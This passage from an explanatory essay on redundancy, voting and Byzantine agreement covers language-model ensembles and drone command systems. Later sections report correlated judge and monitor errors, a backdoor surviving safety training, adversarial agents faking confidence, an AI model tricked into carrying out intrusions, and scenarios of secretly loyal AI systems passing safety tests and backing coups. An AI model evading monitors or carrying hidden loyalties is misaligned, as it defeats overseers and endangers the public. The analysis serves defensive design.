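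Carelessness can have a similar effect. One inspector working alone might miss 10% of faults. If two inspectors rely on each other and so each miss a third, together they miss 11%.

Sagan's earlier book, *The Limits of Safety* (1993), describes how the United States Air Force kept a nuclear-armed B-52 bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether the base was still there if communications failed. On 21 January 1968, the bomber caught fire and crashed near the base without a nuclear explosion. Sagan argues that a nuclear explosion could have destroyed the radar and its backup at once, and that commanders might have mistaken it for the start of a Soviet attack.

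Todd La Porte, who studied organisations with unusually good safety records, such as aircraft carrier crews, replied to Sagan's book in 1994. He objected that Sagan was attacking a position nobody held, because La Porte's group had described how these organisations work without claiming that redundancy guarantees safety. An engineer could add that each of Sagan's problems has a remedy. For example, an unarmed aircraft could have watched Thule just as well.

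These are fair replies, and Sagan doesn't claim that redundancy always backfires. But someone has to notice the problem before anyone can apply the remedy, and the reliability formulas won't reveal it because they assume that a new copy does no harm to the others.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

A majority vote among different language models is much cheaper than hiring several teams of programmers, but the models have learned from much of the same text.

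Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. This matters for voting because wrong votes do less damage when they are spread over several options.

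Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so models can easily agree in their errors more often than they would by picking at random. More worryingly, pairs of more accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also had nine models judge answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions, a task close to a safety monitor's. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

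Qwen2.5-72B, used as a judge, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). A model that checks another may therefore miss errors it would have made itself.

A group of similar models can add little reliability when their errors are correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.77.

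If N forecasts each have an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. Independent forecasts would give σ²/N, so the N correlated forecasts are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. For three forecasts with ρ = 0.77, that is 3/2.54, or about 1.2. Spiro puts the figure at about 1.3, which is what the formula gives for an unlimited number of such forecasters (1/0.77). *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit for models that are either right or wrong, showing that when their errors are uniformly correlated, the group's error rate need not fall to zero however many models are added.

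The correlation of 0.77 overstates how many mistakes the models share, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome. Three forecasters who all correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors by this measure. Chance doesn't explain all of the models' error, though, since the human crowd on Metaculus had a mean squared error of 0.084 on the same questions, against 0.161 for the best model. The crowd did have the advantage of following the news.

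Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, separated errors that a model repeats from those that vary between attempts. They collected 2.5 million rough numerical estimates from 15 open models. A model's repeated answers to a question varied independently around their average, but that average was often far from the truth. Combining 30 answers from one model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. This matches Eckhardt and Lee's account, in which the questions cause the correlation between errors, even without contact between the agents.

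After three rounds of debate among the agents, the spread of answers within a team had shrunk by 93%, but the error that the whole team shared had hardly changed. An operator would therefore be misled by treating agreement after debate as a sign of accuracy.

Teams that mixed five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams built from a single model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model working alone. The models were fairly small, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the exact figures may not hold for the strongest systems.

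A majority vote can even be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. A vote among 15 models with independent errors would have been right on about 98%, even if each model were right only 75% of the time. At least one of the tested models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting doesn't reliably select the correct model's answer.

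Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), all 67 models were wrong, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that this would happen on only about 2.1% of problems. The size of the gap is uncertain, because 17 problems is a small number and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

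Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose each of three models is wrong on half the questions, and the errors of every pair look independent. All three are never wrong together if the number of wrong models is always even, but they can all be wrong on a quarter of the questions if it is always odd. A developer therefore has to count joint failures directly.

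Some developers still assume that errors are independent. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) report in *The Six Sigma Agent* that up to 13 agents, each wrong 5% of the time, made only 3.4 errors per million actions when they voted. The researchers, who work for the AI company Lyzr, put the error correlation between different model families at about 0.08. With that value, their own formula for correlated errors gives an upper limit of about 4,000 errors per million. The reported rate is consistent with that limit, but the limit is too high to give it much support.

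### A million steps without an error

Voting can work extremely well under the right conditions. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The solver must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The agents correctly made all 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves in the shortest solution.

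Each agent chose one move. For every move, the system collected answers from GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), where k is the required lead. With p = 0.999 and a lead of three, the vote picks the wrong answer about once in a billion moves, so the system would solve the whole puzzle about 99.9% of the time. With a lead of two, it would succeed about 35% of the time. Without voting, the first error would come after about 1,000 moves on average.

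The task was well suited to this method. The prompt contained the full strategy, so an agent only had to apply a fixed rule to the current position. Each step had exactly one right answer, which made votes easy to compare. Before any voting, only about one answer in 1,000 was wrong. The errors also seemed random, since two runs over the same 10,000 steps had no wrong step in common.

That last result is limited evidence, because even with no shared errors found in 10,000 steps, the true rate could still be about 300 in a million. A single step on which the model usually gives the same wrong answer would ruin the solution, because more votes would only confirm the mistake.

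When Meyerson and colleagues kept every answer in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. Discarding malformed and overlong answers removed part of this excess, because such answers often came from confused reasoning. One step still took 18 votes to settle.

The researchers acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the puzzle. They wanted to know whether agents can carry out a very long plan, and largely left open whether the same method works when agents must make the plan. On the estimation questions, the model would usually give a similar wrong answer if asked again, so voting could correct little. Before relying on a vote, a developer can test for this by running the model repeatedly on test questions and checking whether it repeats the same wrong answers.

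### Do alignment methods fail together?

AI developers also combine several alignment methods, techniques meant to keep a system's behaviour in line with what people intend. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine how far these methods fail under the same conditions. Ten methods that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but once in ten times if they always failed under the same conditions.

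Dung and Mai compare seven methods against seven conditions that could defeat them. The methods include training on human ratings, debate between AI systems in front of a human judge, and a proposed "Scientist AI" that would answer questions without pursuing goals. The conditions include a sudden jump in AI capabilities and safety measures that reduce performance so much that developers refuse to use them. Such general conditions can defeat methods that have little in common technically. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the methods share many failure modes, though they also find notable differences.

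Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't measure failure rates, but some experimental evidence supports the concern. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which three standard training methods together failed to remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Goel and colleagues point to research on "unlearning", which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Its developers proposed it as a complement to training the model to refuse harmful requests, but later work found that the two had similar effects.

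Dung and Mai therefore argue that research should often favour methods that fail under different conditions, even if they are individually less reliable. Suppose a developer already has a method that fails in 10% of cases. Adding a method that fails in 5% of cases, all of them among the same 10%, leaves 5% unprotected. Adding one that fails in 30% of cases, independently of the first, leaves 3% unprotected.

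## How do duplicate commanders stay agreed on one set of orders?

The commanders of the imagined drone force all run the same program, but they issue the same orders only if they receive the same input. Suppose a scout's report of an enemy tank reaches only three of the five commanders. Those three order the drones to hold while the other two order them to advance, even though all five are working correctly.

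Lala and Harper, in *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* (1994), list four conditions for redundant computers to produce bit-for-bit identical results: they must start in the same state, receive the same sequence of inputs, carry out the same operations, and stay within a known time of each other. A designer can fix the starting state and the operations before a mission, but the inputs are harder to keep identical because they arrive from outside while the system runs.

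### Four healthy Space Shuttle computers

On 13 May 2008, a Space Shuttle was taking on fuel for mission STS-124. Interface units collected readings from around the vehicle and sent them to all four of its main computers over a shared cable.

NASASpaceflight's *STS-124* (2008) reports that computer 4 received data that didn't match what the others had, and the redundancy software voted it out (a 3-1 split). Three seconds later, the same thing happened to computer 2 (2-1-1). With those two powered down, a routine read of one interface unit's status made computer 3 disagree with computer 1 (1-1-1-1).

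None of them was faulty. NASA's *System Agreement Failures* traces the split to a cracked diode in that interface unit. A diode lets current through in one direction, but the crack ran across the current's path and turned the part into a capacitor, which stores charge. This weakened some of the bits that the unit sent. Whether a computer registered a weak bit depended on its receiver's sensitivity, which varies with manufacture, temperature and supply voltage. Computer 4 apparently had the least sensitive receiver and lost bits first. As the crack widened, the signal became too weak for computer 2 as well.

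Each computer then correctly processed the data it had received, and the vote removed healthy computers while the broken unit kept transmitting. The Honeywell engineer Kevin Driscoll, in *Murphy Was an Optimist*, calls voting-out a "murder mechanism" for this reason. He thinks it is safer to build computers from pairs of processors that check each other and shut down when their results differ. In his view, switching to the Shuttle's separately written backup program probably wouldn't have helped either, presumably because the fifth computer would have read the same weak signals.

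The same kind of failure had happened in a laboratory more than 25 years earlier, after a technician fitted the wrong resistors to the end of a data cable. Signals bounced back and formed a standing wave. Two computers were connected where the wave was strong and two where it was weak, so they split 2-2.

### Why three generals are not enough

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), worked out what it takes to prevent such splits. In their problem, a commanding general sends an order to several lieutenants, and some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, it is the order the commander sent.

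With three generals, one traitor can make agreement impossible. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 claims the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so under any rule, Lieutenant 1 must act the same way in both. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. Lieutenant 1 must therefore also attack when the commander is the traitor. But in that case Lieutenant 2 is loyal, heard "retreat" and, by the same reasoning, must retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

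Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends the order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what it heard, and each follows the majority of its three reports. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still have two true reports each. If the commander lies, the lieutenants are all loyal, so they end up with the same three reports and reach the same decision. If the reports show no majority, they all use the same default, such as retreating.

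In general, coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. If 3f generals could do it, three generals could each play the parts of f of them. A single traitor among the three would control only f parts, so the three could cope with one traitor, which we know is impossible. Lamport and colleagues show that the limit stays the same even if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another. Lala and Harper report that engineers at the Draper Laboratory found the same number in 1973 while designing fault-tolerant clocks, but didn't realise that it also applied to data.

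The number of messages rises quickly with the number of traitors, because each additional traitor requires another round of reports about reports. If every message is sent separately, a single order takes 9 messages with four generals and one traitor, 156 with seven generals and two traitors, and 3,609 with ten generals and three. Designers can combine many of these messages, but they still need the extra rounds.

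On the Shuttle, the interface unit was the commander and the computers were the lieutenants. Connecting all four computers to one cable didn't guarantee a common input because, as Lamport and colleagues had warned, some receivers can read a marginal signal as 0 and others as 1. To agree, the computers would have had to exchange the values they had received. NASA concludes that four computers could have tolerated the fault if the software had handled it correctly. The theory requires the two-round exchange for every input, but according to Lala and Harper, the Shuttle used it only for inputs that its designers considered critical.

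### Crashes, lies and signatures

If commanders may crash but never send false messages, 2f + 1 of them can tolerate f crashes. With five commanders, up to two may crash, so a commander can't wait for more than three votes, counting its own. Any two groups of three share at least one member. That member won't vote for two different orders, so the groups can't approve contradictory ones.

If up to f commanders can lie, a single commander shared by two groups may vote "advance" in one and "hold" in the other. The groups must therefore share at least f + 1 commanders, so that at least one of them is honest. Any two groups of 2f + 1 commanders, drawn from a total of 3f + 1, overlap by at least that many.

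| Commanders | Crashes tolerated | Liars tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |

With five commanders broadcasting, the drone force can lose two to enemy fire, but it can cope with only one that the enemy has hacked. With three commanders, it can't cope with even one being hacked.

The limit for crashes applies when the other commanders can't tell whether a silent one has stopped. If silence always meant that a commander had stopped, a single survivor could safely take over. But on a battlefield, a silent commander may be out of radio range and still giving orders to the drones around it.

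If nobody can forge or alter another general's signed order, Lieutenant 2 can no longer misquote the commander. When a treacherous commander sends two lieutenants different signed orders, they exchange copies, see that the commander is the traitor, and both apply the same rule for such cases. Lamport and colleagues prove that signatures let the loyal generals agree no matter how many traitors there are.

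But the lieutenants have to know when to stop waiting for further messages, so messages need a known maximum delay and the lieutenants' clocks must stay roughly in step. If an enemy can jam the radio for an unknown length of time, tolerating f liars again requires 3f + 1 commanders, even with signatures, because a liar can sign two conflicting orders and show each to a different group.

### When the commanders lose contact with each other

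During a partition, the commanders on one side can't find out what the others have seen or ordered. They can stop issuing orders until contact returns, or carry on and risk contradicting the other side. Eric Brewer proposed in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002, that no system can guarantee both consistency (all nodes give the same up-to-date answer) and availability (every working node answers) while a partition lasts. This result is called the CAP theorem, after consistency, availability and partition tolerance.

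Suppose jamming splits five commanders into groups of three and two, and the quorum is three. The group of three can still approve orders, but the group of two can't, so drones that hear only those two get no new orders. If the designer lets the smaller group approve orders too, every drone keeps receiving them, but the two parts of the force may work against each other.

Now the group of three splits too, leaving groups of two, two and one. No group has a quorum, so the force gets no new orders even though all five commanders are intact. Lowering the quorum to two would let both pairs issue orders, which could contradict each other.

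A more careful design lets the group of three, while it is still together, record that it now has three members and needs only two votes. If one of them drops out, the remaining two can continue. The other pair still has only two votes out of five, so it gives no orders. But if a shell destroys the active pair, the other three commanders can't take over even after they reconnect, because the record held by the one that dropped out last requires two votes from the group of three, and it has only its own. The human generals would have to restart the system. The Shuttle's computers shrank their group in a similar way, from four to three to two, and two computers that disagree have no majority.

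A disagreement over a single message can also cause a partition. NASA describes radiation tests on TTP/C, a network for drive-by-wire cars. The radiation upset one chip's timing so that it transmitted slightly too early or too late. Chips with fast clocks accepted an early message that chips with slower clocks rejected. The protocol prevents chips that disagree like this from communicating, so the network split in two. Chips in the smaller group were supposed to shut down, which works if the fault is brief. In several tests, however, the faulty chip kept transmitting and dividing the remaining chips until the whole system failed. Later versions of the chip are better protected against such upsets.

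### The dispute over the drone force

The commenter who described the drone force considered such splits manageable because its commanders are stateless, which means the program keeps no memory of its own between frames. In each frame, it works out orders from new observations and the values the commanders agreed on in the previous frame. A commander that misses a few frames can rejoin by loading the latest agreed values. If a whole group was cut off, the software can merge the two groups' maps of the battlefield, or choose one map as the master copy and add the other group's current observations.

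TLW replied that it is harmless for one commander to miss an update, but not for about half of them to miss it. In the example of the enemy tank, suppose each drone hears three of the five commanders, chosen at random, and follows the majority. About 30% of the drones would hear both uninformed commanders and advance, while the rest would hold. If the designer required three matching orders, no drone would advance, but only one in ten would hear all three informed commanders. The other 90% would get no valid order.

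TLW also doubted that a useful commander could be stateless, because it has to keep track of, for example, an enemy soldier who has walked behind a building. If the program doesn't store that information, every frame of data has to include it, and the capacity of the radio link limits how much information the commander can use. The commenter proposed sending only the changes, as the strategy game *Age of Empires* did over telephone modems. TLW pointed out that a commander can't use a list of changes without the earlier version of the data, and that *Age of Empires* stays consistent by making the players wait when a connection fails.

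The commenter later explained that the commander's memory is stored in a database outside the program. This makes the program easier to test and restart, but the databases on the two sides of a partition can still diverge.

### Two armies and two paths

TLW used a small war game to show why merging the records afterwards may not be enough. Armies A and B are allies against army X, which beats either of them alone but loses to both together. Two paths, P and Q, lead from X's base to the allies' bases. A watches P, and B watches Q. X can attack along either path or stay home to defend. X has the stronger economy, so the allies lose unless they destroy its army or its base. Its army is also faster, so X wins if the two sides attack each other's bases.

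As long as A and B can talk, they always win. If X is on one of the paths, the ally watching that path reports it, and both armies go there. If both paths are empty, X must be at its base, and both armies march there.

Suppose the link fails and X attacks along Q. B sees the attack and moves to meet it. A knows only that P is empty, so X could be on Q or at home. A guesses that X is at home and marches on X's base. X defeats B and destroys the allies' bases. When the link comes back, A and B can merge their records without conflict, but A's army is still in the wrong place.

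TLW calculates that X can win half the time by choosing at random between staying at home and attacking along one of the paths. The allies can limit X to half only if they agree in advance what to do if the link fails. They could toss one coin before the battle to decide whether an army that sees an empty path should assume that X is on the other path or at home. They would then win half the time whatever X did. If each army instead tossed its own coin after the link failed, X could stay at home and the allies would win only 25% of the time, because both coins would have to send them to its base. Sharing one coin doubles that to 50%, and a working link would raise it to 100%.

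The commenter is right that software can merge two maps, and that may be enough for a record of blocked roads. But software can't undo a shot or recall an army in time. A designer could therefore let groups that have lost contact take reversible actions separately, but require a quorum for irreversible ones. Even this wouldn't save the allies in TLW's game, because an army that waits for a quorum also loses.

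### Can language-model agents agree?

Conventional programs can follow an agreement protocol exactly, but language-model agents often try to agree by discussion. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested how well this works. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents had to settle on one whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer it. In every round, the agents sent each other a number with a short justification and then voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

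With no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of sixteen. Most failed runs ran out of time before the agents reached a decision. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models tested, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Mentioning in the prompt that some agents might be malicious lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

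When one to four saboteurs joined groups of eight honest agents, the groups succeeded even less often, but the honest agents seldom settled on an invalid number. The saboteurs mainly prevented the groups from reaching any decision. They had to send the same message to everyone, so the experiment did not test the trick that defeats three generals, which is sending different messages to different recipients.

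Both models are small, and stronger ones may do better. But in the runs without saboteurs, having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed in the first round would have succeeded every time. A developer can let the agents make the proposals and use a few lines of ordinary code to settle which one they all adopt.

### Six faulty agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) claim in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that their weighted voting method works even when six of seven agents (85.7%) are faulty. Under the classical limit, a group of seven can tolerate only two agents that send false messages.

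In their method, every answer comes with a confidence score. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if it has a higher score than its own, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. In one version, the agents state their own confidence. In the other, a probe (a small classifier trained on answers marked correct or incorrect) uses a model's internal activity to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. When every agent could communicate with every other, all seven agents in the probe version reached the right answer on all ten maths questions and all ten safety questions. Stated confidence did much worse on the safety questions, raising the agents' average accuracy only from 26% to 30%.

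This doesn't contradict the classical limit, which allows for traitors that send anything they like, including different messages to different generals. The faulty agents were weaker models giving their normal answers, such as GPT-3.5-turbo in a group with GPT-4o-mini, and weren't trying to deceive anyone. The researchers had chosen questions that separated the weaker models from the stronger ones.

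The questions also had right answers, and the probe had learned to recognise signs of them. With such evidence, one correct agent can outweigh six mistaken ones. The generals can rely only on each other's messages, as can commanders choosing between two equally good routes. With six traitors among seven generals, the problem is also what Lamport and colleagues call "vacuous", because the one loyal general has nobody to agree with.

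Lee, Yun and colleagues (May 2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, criticised the method for assuming that faulty agents report their confidence honestly. They tested it on groups of four stronger agents, two weaker ones and an adversary that gave a weak model's answers and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. On 100 maths problems, the stronger agents were right about 80% of the time before the exchange and 41% to 50% afterwards. They also grouped four agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with three adversaries on problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, and the GPT-5.6 Sol agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 10%.

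The criticism clearly applies to stated confidence. A probe is harder to fool if one trusted operator runs all the models and takes the readings, but an agent on someone else's computer could report false readings.

Lee and colleagues propose that each agent score its neighbours' answers itself and discard up to three that score lower than its own. The majority answer on the 100 maths problems was then right 79% to 80% of the time. The method needs many model calls, with seven agents making 91 to complete six rounds on one question. It also depends on agents recognising a right answer, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may discard correct ones. Even with this method, the accuracy of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents in the tournament test fell from 100% to 93%. Those agents made up four of the seven and all started with the right answer, so a majority vote on the first answers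 would have been right every time.

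## How are orders protected, and what follows if the centre is captured?

A vote among five commanders protects a drone force only if each drone can tell which commander sent which order. An enemy that can send messages in the name of all five can forge a majority without capturing any of them. A well-designed agent therefore checks who sent an order, whether it is new, whether the sender is authorized to give it and, for grave orders, how many people have approved it.

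### Checking an order

To prove who sent an order, the sender attaches a short code that depends on both the order and a secret key. If anyone changes the order, the code no longer matches. In the simplest scheme, sender and receiver hold the same key, so any machine that can check the code can also produce it. A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The commander signs with a private key, and the drones check the signature with a public key that can't create one. An enemy who captures an ordinary drone therefore doesn't get the key needed to sign orders.

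A signature doesn't prove that an order is new. This morning's order to advance still carries a valid signature this afternoon, so an enemy who recorded it could send it again. To prevent such replays, commanders number their orders or stamp them with the time, and drones reject any order that is out of sequence or too old. But a drone that restarts may lose count, and one with a wrong clock may reject good orders.

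An order can be genuine and new and still exceed the sender's authority, so designers limit the orders each key can authorise. The commander of one building might be able to move the building's ten drones within a few streets, but not release weapons outside that area. An enemy who stole that commander's key would be bound by the same limits.

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that an AI model shouldn't enforce these limits on itself. He cites a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. The attackers passed the operation off to a model as an authorised defensive exercise, and the model then carried out most of an intrusion into about thirty organisations. Oktenli wants a separate mechanism to check authority at the point of action, ideally anchored in hardware that the AI system doesn't control. He also warns that checking each action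 in isolation misses harm that builds up over many permitted steps.

Permissions can also expire. If a commander's authority lapses after ten minutes unless the generals renew it, a stolen key works for at most ten minutes after they stop renewing that authority. For high-stakes actions, Oktenli proposes that the system wait a limited time for approval and abort if none arrives. A drone could still reposition itself or collect sensor data without approval, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a human's explicit approval. His article reports no tests of such a system. It also doesn't discuss that an enemy can prevent the strike by jamming the link, just as jamming could send home a drone force that returns to base when it loses contact.

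### One key or many?

In the discussion under *Postmodern Warfare*, the commenter who described the drone force proposed encrypting its messages with one shared key. TLW objected that the drones have to broadcast their observations for the commanders to work, so an enemy who learned the key could read everything the drones' sensors picked up.

TLW is right, and a shared key creates risks beyond eavesdropping. If the key also authenticates orders, one captured drone can impersonate all the commanders. When each of five commanders signs with their own private key, a thief who steals one key gets only one vote out of five, and the generals can tell the drones to ignore that key. With a shared key, they would have to replace it on every machine, using a radio link that the enemy can now read.

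Separate keys don't fully answer TLW's objection, because any vehicle that runs a copy of a commander must be able to read the reports the commander uses. An enemy who captures that vehicle with its keys intact can read them too.

The commenter doubted that this would matter much, since the enemy would still need more armed vehicles to win. TLW replied with the example of matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The game is even if neither player knows the other's choice, but a player who does know wins every time. TLW also offered to play chess without a queen against an opponent who couldn't see TLW's pieces. The commenter may be right about a war in which one side is hopelessly outgunned, but TLW has the better argument when the forces are evenly matched.

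To protect captured machines, the commenter relied on thermite to burn the electronics and on battery-backed key stores, which lose the key when the power goes. TLW noted that attackers have repeatedly broken secure chips designed to protect keys. The damage from a compromised key depends on how many machines share it. Suppose the self-destruct mechanism works 99 times out of 100 and the enemy captures 100 drones. The chance that at least one key survives is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. One surviving key exposes the whole force if all the drones share it, but only one machine if each has its own. To keep the risk to a shared key below 1% across those 100 captures, the mechanism could fail only about once in 10,000 captures. Battery-backed stores are worth having alongside separate keys, provided they don't also erase the keys of working drones after a hard landing.

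They also disagreed about what an enemy could learn from a captured program. The commenter argued that the enemy would get only compiled code and neural network files, without the simulators and testing tools that make up 99% of the work. That is a good reason to think the enemy couldn't build its own drones from the wreckage, but TLW worried that the enemy could search the network for weaknesses, which doesn't require those tools. The commenter claimed that near-optimal agents have no weaknesses worth finding, and TLW asked for evidence that training in simulation produces such agents. TLW is more convincing on this point, but also granted that defenders have countermeasures and called the contest a cat-and-mouse game.

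### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the legitimate authority orders their use, because otherwise they deter nobody, and they must never work without such an order. Specialists call this the always/never problem. It is hard because many measures that help meet one requirement make the other harder to meet. Giving launch codes to more officers makes it more likely that one of them can respond after an attack on the capital, but also that a rogue officer or a thief will have a code.

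A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon so that nobody can arm it without the code. The soldiers who guard or carry the weapon can't use it until someone higher up releases the code. Later models disable themselves after a few wrong attempts. President Kennedy ordered the locks in 1962 for American weapons stationed in NATO countries, where allied forces held some of them.

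The lock adds a way for the weapon to fail when it is needed, because the code may not arrive. For decades the US Navy left such locks off its submarine-launched missiles, since a submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that for years the Air Force set the unlock code of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies this.

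### How many key-holders should approve?

Designers can adjust the balance between "always" and "never" by requiring a quorum of key-holders. Suppose five people each hold a key, and each has a 5% chance of being compromised, for example through bribery or hacking, and a 10% chance of being unreachable. Assume these events are all independent. Misuse is possible if the number of compromised holders reaches the quorum, and a lockout occurs if fewer holders than the quorum can be reached.

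| Keys needed | Chance of misuse | Chance of lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

With a quorum of three, for example, misuse requires at least three of the five holders to be compromised. The probability of this is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 0.12%.

The best quorum depends on how bad misuse is compared with a lockout. In this example, requiring three of the five keys minimises the expected harm if misuse is between about 0.4 and 65 times as bad as a lockout. Above that, requiring four is better, and requiring all five makes sense only if misuse is more than about 11,000 times as bad.

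These figures assume that compromised holders approve bad orders but don't block good ones. If they also withhold approval, the chance of a lockout with a quorum of three rises from 0.9% to 2.4%.

The key-holders must also be independent, as must safety monitors that vote. No quorum protects against a flaw that compromises all five key-holders at once, which could happen if they use the same model of phone. Language-model agents that all ran on similar models would make poor key-holders for the same reason. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this kind of shared failure "monoculture collapse" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*.

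Cryptographers can build the quorum into the signing key by dividing it into, say, five shares, so that any three holders can produce a signature together but two can't. No single device needs to contain the whole key, so a thief has to break into at least three.

### A more valuable target

The more reliably agents obey their centre, the more an enemy gains by capturing it. Suppose a force of 1,000 drones has ten drones under each squad commander, ten squads under each company commander, and ten companies under the top commander. An attacker who takes over the top commander controls all 1,000 drones, compared with ten for a squad commander. The attacker might therefore spend up to 100 times as much on capturing the top commander, and the designer has to protect it accordingly.

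A captured headquarters is less useful to an enemy when the subordinates are human, because some of them will question or refuse a strange order. If agents obey every correctly signed order, the enemy faces no refusals. By capturing the centre instead of destroying it, an enemy can use the force rather than just disable it.

Authentication gives no protection when the legitimate commander gives an abusive order. In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Officers check that the order is genuine, and two launch officers have to act together, but nobody has to approve the president's decision. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

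### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove leaders' need for human cooperation, which has always limited what they can do. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse an illegal order. A leader whose robots had fully replaced soldiers would no longer need to persuade them. The argument concerns AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development and hacking. The systems available when the paper was published were far less capable.

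The machines could be openly loyal to a leader. In one of the paper's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first. The robots then sometimes obey orders that are authentic but illegal.

An executive at an AI company could also make its systems secretly loyal to that executive. These systems could build the same loyalty into their successors, including military ones, which would pass their safety tests and later act against the government. The official hierarchy could still look sound, because the executive isn't part of it.

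A small group with exclusive access to the best hacking tools could also seize the machines from outside. This would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of them and reused the same software, because a few flaws could expose the whole force to attack.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that no one person control enough military systems to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials or need the approval of several senior ones, possibly with a judicial veto. Governments would buy military AI from more than one provider. Developers would train their systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. Auditors would check for such loyalties using access to the training data and the model's internals, and the developers' security would have to withstand even their own executives.

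A quorum at the top addresses the gap that authentication leaves, but it needs independent key-holders, and heads of state often appoint the senior officials who might hold the keys. If a president can rely on three of the five holders, a quorum of three is no obstacle. A judge whom the president can't dismiss would add more protection than another general loyal to the president.

Buying from several providers limits how much of the force a single secret loyalty can affect. But as the paper notes, coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If a third of the machines turn on the government, the rest help only if someone can order them to respond in time.

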